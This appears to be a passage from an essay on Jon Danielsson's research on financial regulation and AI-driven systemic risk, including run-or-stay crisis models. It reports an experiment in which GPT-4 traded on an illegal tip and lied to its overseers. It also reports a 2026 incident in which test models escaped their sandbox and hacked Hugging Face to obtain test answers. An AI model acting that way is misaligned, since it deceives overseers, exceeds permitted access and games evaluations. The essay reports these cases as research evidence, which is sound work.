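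### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Danielsson had already discussed liability a few months before Quinn's review. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and the bank collapsed on 10 March 2023. Nine days later the Swiss government arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS.

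Danielsson and Charles Goodhart responded on 25 March 2023 with a VoxEU column, *What Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse tell us about financial regulations*. Under the rules introduced after 2008, neither bank should have failed. Danielsson and Goodhart traced those rules to the belief that authorities can identify and measure every important risk. They thought the authorities were trying to maintain growth, control inflation and keep the financial system stable all at once, and that this was impossible.

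The two economists wanted policy to focus on shock absorption and on moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when others will bear the losses. Senior managers could be liable for a multiple of their investment in the bank, and chief executives perhaps without limit. They argued that bankers with that much at stake would need far fewer rules, but predicted that the authorities would instead "double down" on stricter regulation and more capital.

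Credit Suisse is good evidence for their view, because it still met its capital and liquidity requirements a few days before the rescue. SVB is weaker evidence. The risk that bond prices will fall when interest rates rise is one of the easiest to measure, and American regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2019. Fullenkamp (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank Inter Alia*, blamed weak supervision and called for better supervisors and faster emergency lending, which seems the more natural lesson. European bankers saw little reason to change their own rules, and Finance Finland's *Would European regulation have helped the American Silicon Valley Bank* concluded that the collapse had exposed no real gaps in them.

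### The case for buffers and common rules

Mark Carney said in 2017 that the reforms since 2008 had "fixed the fault lines that caused the global financial crisis". He was then governor of the Bank of England and head of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulation internationally. There are good arguments for his approach. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, so a regulator doesn't have to predict the next shock. Common standards discourage countries from attracting banks with lax rules and make it easier for investors to compare banks. The post-crisis Basel III accord also includes a capital buffer that authorities can raise when credit grows quickly and release in a downturn. Danielsson's own results suggest that periods of fast credit growth are the right time to raise it.

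He answers that buffers are expensive and that none can protect a bank against a very large shock. He also doubts that authorities will adjust them at the right time, because the measures authorities rely on look reassuring before a crisis and alarming after it. In late 2020 he pointed out that central banks had just rescued the financial system for the second time in 12 years, and argued that they couldn't call the rescue a success if the promise of one had created the problem. This is a fair point about moral hazard, but it is less relevant to bank capital, because much of the trouble in March 2020 began in bond markets and investment funds.

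Danielsson objects to common rules built on risk models, not to capital requirements as such. In September 2008 he recommended leverage ratios, which compare a bank's capital with its total assets. A leverage ratio can also be a common standard, but it needs no risk model. In 2011 he backed Britain when it wanted stricter capital standards than the EU minimum.

### The website

Danielsson collects his shorter writing on modelsandrisk.org. The oldest entry is "Blame the models", from 8 May 2008, and nearly everything before 2015 is a column he wrote for VoxEU. In 2015 he began adding short notes, several about the Swiss central bank's sudden decision that January to stop holding down the franc. One of these notes is dated several days before the decision, so the site's dates are not entirely reliable.

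The columns and notes have appeared side by side ever since. Most are about risk measurement and regulation, but some cover Iceland, Brexit and programming languages. *Why do we rely so much on models* (Danielsson, 2016), a typical short essay, sorts people into believers in a true model, sceptics who accept that models can be wrong, and "nihilistic rejectionists". The site also has appendices to his research, including volatility charts for each country in the two historical studies.

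Thirteen entries up to October 2025 carry the tag "cryptocurrencies". In 2018 he saw no point in them, and in November 2022 he announced the beginning of their end. Bitcoin later rose above $100,000, in December 2024. Despite his scepticism, he opposed an aggressive government response, and by June 2023 he wanted the financial system to adopt crypto's best ideas.

Another 14 entries are tagged "AI", 11 of them from July 2023 or later. Their dates and summaries make the site a convenient index to his work on AI.

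Only two entries cover climate. In October 2022 Danielsson wrote that climate change and systemic risk strongly affect each other, though he thought much of the research misunderstood how. "Climate risk does not affect systemic financial risk", dated 22 February 2025, took a harder line, arguing that bringing climate into financial regulation would probably backfire, doing nothing to limit climate damage and perhaps even making the financial system less stable.

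Many central bankers disagree. Carney warned in a 2015 speech that a sudden change in climate policy or technology could make investors revalue many assets at once. In 2019 the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, concluded that climate change is a source of financial risk and falls within their responsibilities. The danger depends largely on speed, because banks can adjust their lending to damage that builds up over decades but would have little time to react to an abrupt fall in prices. Danielsson's theory of forced sales gives some support to Carney's view, since it describes how such a fall could force investors to sell and push prices down further.

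In "Five systemic threats and what to do about them", published on 2 April 2025, Danielsson warned that authorities focus too much on crises that start inside the financial system. The five external dangers he listed were populism, debt-driven "death spirals", manufactured tensions, artificial intelligence and geopolitics. He wanted authorities to prepare for them by pursuing resilience and growth through deregulation and diversification, instead of trying to remove risk from the system.

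The emphasis on outside threats is surprising from an economist who had spent two decades drawing attention to dangers within the financial system. But he had already written in 2023 that political events such as Brexit and Russia's invasion of Ukraine create systemic risk, and that unelected regulators have little power or legitimacy to deal with them. Artificial intelligence fits the list of outside threats less well, because financial institutions are adopting it themselves and much of the danger he sees comes from how their systems may react to one another.

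## How he came to write on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Danielsson came to artificial intelligence (AI) through computer security. By 2016 several authorities, including the Bank of England, were describing hacking as a threat to the whole financial system. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) disagreed in *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, a VoxEU column published that June. They argued that systemic crises come from excessive risk-taking by financial institutions. A computer failure can't cause such risk-taking, so it can at most trigger a crisis for which the conditions already exist.

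If a country's cash machines stop working for a few days in normal times, the failure is an expensive nuisance, because people expect the machines to come back. On 1 October 2008 it might have been much worse, because people were converting their bank balances into cash, and Britain and the euro area were perhaps only hours from running out of notes. An attacker who wants to cause a systemic crisis therefore has to be lucky, stay hidden for years until the right moment, or create the panic first. Danielsson and his co-authors thought that only the largest states could manage this, and that such a state could do as much damage by financial means, such as refusing to pay its foreign debts.

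*Could a Cyber Attack Cause a Systemic Impact in the Financial Sector?*, a Bank of England paper of 2018, cites the column but finds a credible case for linking cyber risk to systemic risk. Its position is still close to the column's, because it also expresses doubt that most attackers other than states could do systemic damage, and it could cite no example of an attack that had harmed the wider economy.

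### Go and the financial system

Danielsson began writing about AI in November 2017 with another VoxEU column, *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) expanded the argument in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*. Andreas Uthemann, an economist now at the Bank of Canada, has been his main co-author on the subject since.

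Google's AlphaGo Zero had just taught itself the board game Go from the rules alone, and after three days it could beat the program that had defeated the world champion. Go suits a machine because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the opponent wants only to win. The three economists thought much of microprudential supervision was similarly suited to machines. Supervisors have a written rulebook and plenty of data, and they can check one bank or one position at a time. A supervisor's system could even query a bank's system directly, an idea that Danielsson later made one of his main proposals.

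Financial stability is harder to divide into parts, because the worst dangers often lie in unnoticed connections between institutions. The stock market crash of 1987 cost American investors about $600 billion but barely affected the real economy. Losses on subprime mortgages in 2008 were under $250 billion even on extreme assumptions, yet they nearly destroyed the financial system, because banks had packaged the loans into securities and often guaranteed their liquidity. Nobody had data on what would happen when those guarantees failed, so an AI system would have had nothing to learn from.

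Danielsson expected AI to focus on the risks it can measure and to push banks towards the same best-performing models, so that the banks would buy and sell together. He also worried about what he called optimisation against the system. A trader looking for a gap in the rules has to search only one part of the financial system, while the supervisor has to watch all of it, and a machine that follows fixed rules is easier to outwit. The longer paper suggests letting the supervisor's AI vary its reactions at random, though its authors doubted that officials would accept this. Danielsson predicted "lower volatility but fatter tails", meaning calmer markets on most days and more very large losses. He reasoned from earlier crises and had no data on AI to test the prediction.

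The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published a revised version as *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. In it Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) named four dangers: procyclicality, unknown unknowns, excessive trust, and optimisation against the system. They also explained more fully why AI's success at games is weak evidence of how it would perform in finance. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because its opponent had the same aim. But a financial authority faces banks, funds and foreign governments whose aims it may not know, and new kinds of firm keep entering the market.

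The more original part of the argument concerned trust. A system that does well at simple tasks is given harder ones, which saves money at each step. The longer it runs, the less the staff understand how it models the financial system, and the riskier it becomes to switch it off.

### AI as a central banker

In VoxEU columns of 2020 and 2023, Danielsson and his co-authors imagined AI as a central banker. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argued that AI could check compliance, look for fraud and make routine forecasts, since the data are ample, the rules rarely change during the work, and most mistakes do little harm. It would have more difficulty with systemic crises, because they are rare and officials often discover what they want to achieve only once one has begun.

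Resolving a crisis is also partly political. Ministers, central bankers, judges and private bankers all take part, with different interests, and they may change the law overnight, as Switzerland did to rescue Credit Suisse. In Sweden's 1992 crisis, the central bank split failed banks into a good part and a bad part, a solution with little precedent.

Danielsson and Uthemann used the program EURISKO to show how hard it is to give a machine complete instructions. In the 1980s it beat human players in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The rules didn't forbid this, and no human admiral needs a rule against it. Danielsson and Uthemann also cited an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who told the language model GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal share tip. The model traded on the tip and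 gave its overseers a false explanation.

The two economists thought that if an authority limited AI to giving advice, the limit would not last, because officials who depend on one source of advice eventually have no practical alternative to following it. They also expected supervisors and banks to buy their systems from the same few companies. A flaw that led a bank's system to recommend something harmful might then also keep the supervisor's system from noticing the harm. They advised authorities to use different systems from the banks and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

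Their description of AI as mere pattern matching dates from the period of GPT-4, and better models weaken that objection because they can reason about unfamiliar situations. The shortage of facts is a stronger objection. In a policy brief for central banks, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) pointed out that nobody had collected much of the data that would have revealed the dangers of 2008, and that the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest. Even a very capable model can't work out how a finance minister will react to a crisis if the minister doesn't know.

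### Run or stay

Danielsson's most developed work on AI is *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, which Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) circulated as a working paper before the *Journal of Financial Stability* published it in 2025. The paper is theoretical and contains no data.

The theory starts from what Danielsson calls the "one day in a thousand" problem. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, bankruptcy is a distant prospect and a financial firm tries to maximise profit. On the remaining day it cares only about survival, so it hoards cash, sells what it can and stops lending. A thousand trading days is about four years, so the recent data used to train a system may not include the behaviour that matters most.

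On that day each investor must choose whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Suppose an investor who stays gains £1 if the financial system survives and loses £1 if it fails. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. The system fails if too many investors run.

Suppose the system can survive as long as fewer than 40% of investors leave. Everyone would gain if they all stayed. But an investor who doesn't know what the others will do, and treats every possible number of runners as equally likely, sees only a 40% chance of survival. The expected result of staying is 0.4 × £2 − £1, a loss of 20p, so the investor runs. The others make the same calculation and run too, and the system collapses even though it could have survived. Economists use the term strategic complementarity for the way one person's decision to run makes running more attractive to everyone else.

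The break-even point is

θ* = c/b,

where θ is the share of investors whose departure the system can withstand, c is the cost of staying and b is the payoff if the system survives. In the example θ* is 0.5, and there is a crisis whenever the system's resilience is below that.

Danielsson and Uthemann considered three ways AI might change the game. The first is better information, which leaves the threshold θ* unchanged but makes behaviour more extreme, so that nearly all investors stay if θ is just above it and run if θ is just below it. The second is common data. If investors all rely on the same precise signal, a crisis can break out simply because each expects the others to run.

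The third is speed. Assume that AI investors always get out when they try to, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that use AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all investors are human, 0.40 when half use AI and 0.50 when all do. Slow investors who fail to sell help keep the system going because their money stays in it. As AI replaces them, the system needs more resilience to avoid a crisis.

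Each player in the game moves once, so it can't show how long a crisis would last. Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately that AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. The first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so every firm wants to act before the others, and machines can act almost at once. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs withdrew from the American stock market together.

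In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his lecture slides, Danielsson (2026) used the case of Archegos to illustrate the advantage of selling first. Archegos was an American investment firm that had borrowed from several banks to bet on a small number of shares, and it collapsed in March 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold quickly and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. People made these decisions, and although the case shows why a bank would want a faster system, it doesn't show what happens when every bank has one.

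AI can also calm markets. If a shock looks manageable, the profitable response is to stay in the market and perhaps buy, so AI may absorb most small disturbances. This is the 2017 prediction of lower volatility and fatter tails, with a mechanism added.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a sharp fall. Danielsson and Uthemann doubted these would be enough. High-frequency trading programs mostly trade one security or a few closely related ones, while an AI system can work across many markets and may learn to anticipate a suspension. Switching off an AI system may also do harm if a bank depends on it to manage its cash.

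### What the authorities should do

In the VoxEU column *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) recommended that authorities build their own AI systems and expertise, and put their financial stability staff in charge of them rather than the IT department. Because few authorities can match the best private systems, he also expected them to buy some of what they need from outside companies.

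His second proposal is a direct link between the authorities' AI and the banks'. In 2024 the Bank of England ran an exercise that asked financial firms how they would respond to a severe shock, combined their answers and asked again. With AI-to-AI links, it could repeat the process much faster and many more times, and test a rescue before announcing it. But this works only if the answers are honest, and Danielsson himself often cites the insider-trading experiment, in which the model misled the people supervising it.

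He also wants central banks to set up lending or asset-purchase facilities that start automatically. Officials usually prefer to decide case by case and not reveal their plans in advance, but an AI-driven crisis may be over before they finish a meeting. If a central bank promised to act once prices had fallen by 10%, nobody would gain from a strategy that pays off only after a fall of 15%. The promise might prevent a run without the bank spending anything.

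This proposal is awkward for an economist who complained in 2020 that the expectation of rescue encourages risk-taking. In his Basel talk, *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) argued that clear triggers would keep moral hazard low, but he accepted that firms could exploit a badly designed facility. He and Uthemann have also proposed a register of the AI systems firms use for important tasks, and federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without handing over their data.

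In the 2023 paper, he and Uthemann wanted AI systems to explain how they reach their conclusions. He has since changed his mind. By the end of 2025 he was telling supervisors to stop asking for this, which he considered impossible because the explanations that models produce afterwards are incomplete and often wrong.

### The response

Danielsson has presented these arguments to the officials they concern. He gave a keynote, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, at the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system (Danielsson, 2023). He also presented *AI and Systemic Risk* at an event linked to the ESRB and the Bank of Finland (Danielsson, 2024). In December 2025 he spoke at a research conference on banking supervision in Basel, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central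 banks, hosts his slides.

The ESRB's scientific advisers cite him repeatedly. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine (the discussant for the 2023 paper) and colleagues summarised the advisers' December 2025 report on AI in a policy note. They agree with Danielsson and Uthemann that regulation alone can't contain the risks, that supervisors need their own AI, and that central banks may have to lend faster. But they think recalibrating existing tools, above all capital and liquidity requirements, is probably enough for now. They accept that the concentration of suppliers and the spread of similar models may eventually require more fundamental changes.

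Their evidence on how firms use AI makes the danger look less immediate. Banks use it most often for customer support, money laundering checks, fraud detection and client profiling, and asset managers use it mainly to help people make investment decisions. Danielsson says that treasury departments, which manage a bank's cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banks, but his slides give no figures. He accepts that people still make the decisions in much of finance.

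Others doubt that AI brings any new kind of risk. In a reprint of his 2025 column, *AI and stability*, Danielsson wrote, without naming anyone, that they see AI as one more in a long line of technologies and think the authorities can carry on as usual. He replied that AI creates new risks that could make crises faster and more vicious. His own model partly supports the sceptics. In it, AI and human investors have the same goal and differ only in how well and how quickly they act, so any technology that let everyone sell at once would raise the threshold in the same way. By August 2026 he was saying that AI amplifies familiar vulnerabilities rather than replacing them. The remaining disagreement is whether the difference in speed is large enough to need new institutions. The argument for them rests mostly on how slowly officials now respond.

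Danielsson treats AI as a "rational maximising agent", a system that picks the best action for a given goal. There is reason to doubt this too, because a language model that invents facts is not maximising any goal a bank would recognise, and the same model may act differently when someone rewords its instructions. Danielsson chose the definition because it matches how economists already think, so he can use their existing models. He adds that generative AI gets most of the attention but that other types may matter more in finance. His answer is reasonable for a trading system trained to earn profits but weaker for a chatbot that advises a bank's treasurer. The assumption matters less to the run-or-stay game than it seems to, because economists also assume that the human investors are rational maximisers.

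### His position in 2026

In Basel in December 2025, Danielsson arranged the risks of AI by mechanism, covering how the financial system reacts to AI, the difficulty of giving AI clear objectives, strategic complementarities, and monoculture. His August 2026 slides are closer to a supervisor's list of things to watch: cyber attacks, monoculture, supervisors who fall behind the banks, and the use of AI to manage liquidity.

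He now puts cyber attacks first, though he played them down in 2016. He still thinks most do no systemic harm, and he still gives 1 October 2008 as an example of a day when one could have. But AI makes attacks cheaper, and an attacker can also use it to create a panic, for instance with a convincing fake video about a failing bank. An attack on the payment system would be especially dangerous in a crisis, because emergency money from the central bank might not reach the banks that need it.

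He supports this with an event from July 2026. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards off, two models found an unknown software flaw, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Danielsson calls it the first known case of AI carrying out a real attack without human direction. The incident is good evidence that such attacks are possible, though it did not involve a bank or a market under stress.

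His concern about monoculture has moved towards the authorities themselves. They tend to adopt the same few models as the banks, so they may miss the same dangers and then be reassured that everyone agrees. Freely downloadable models only partly solve this, because their makers train them on much the same data. He names only one exception among the authorities, the Bank of Korea, whose platform uses a model developed in South Korea.

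Even an authority with good technology may struggle to keep up. Banks can use AI to find portfolios that satisfy every rule while the underlying risk grows, and then to write the reports that supervisors read. Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance". The threat of fines or prison, which restrains people, has no effect on software. He gives no example of a bank that has done this with AI, although the Icelandic banks' capital ratios show how far people could take it without AI.

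The fourth concern is how a bank's treasury decides whether to run or stay. One bank's AI system withdraws money, prices move, and other banks' systems treat the price change as information and follow. If the systems keep learning, they in effect train one another without communicating directly. Danielsson adds that a system has a stronger incentive to run if it predicts that official help will arrive too late.

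He treats the boom in AI investment as a separate matter. In *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, a VoxEU column of October 2025, he and Macrae argued that a bubble in a new technology can benefit society even if investors lose heavily, as long as they paid with their own money. Yahoo lost out to Google, but the internet remained. Debt makes the boom more dangerous, especially when banks hold it. Pension funds, insurers and bondholders can mostly absorb their own losses, whereas losses at banks reduce lending and can disrupt payments. His systemic worry is therefore that banks' exposure to AI debt could be too opaque for supervisors to see it building up. The 2026 slides do not estimate how much AI debt banks hold.
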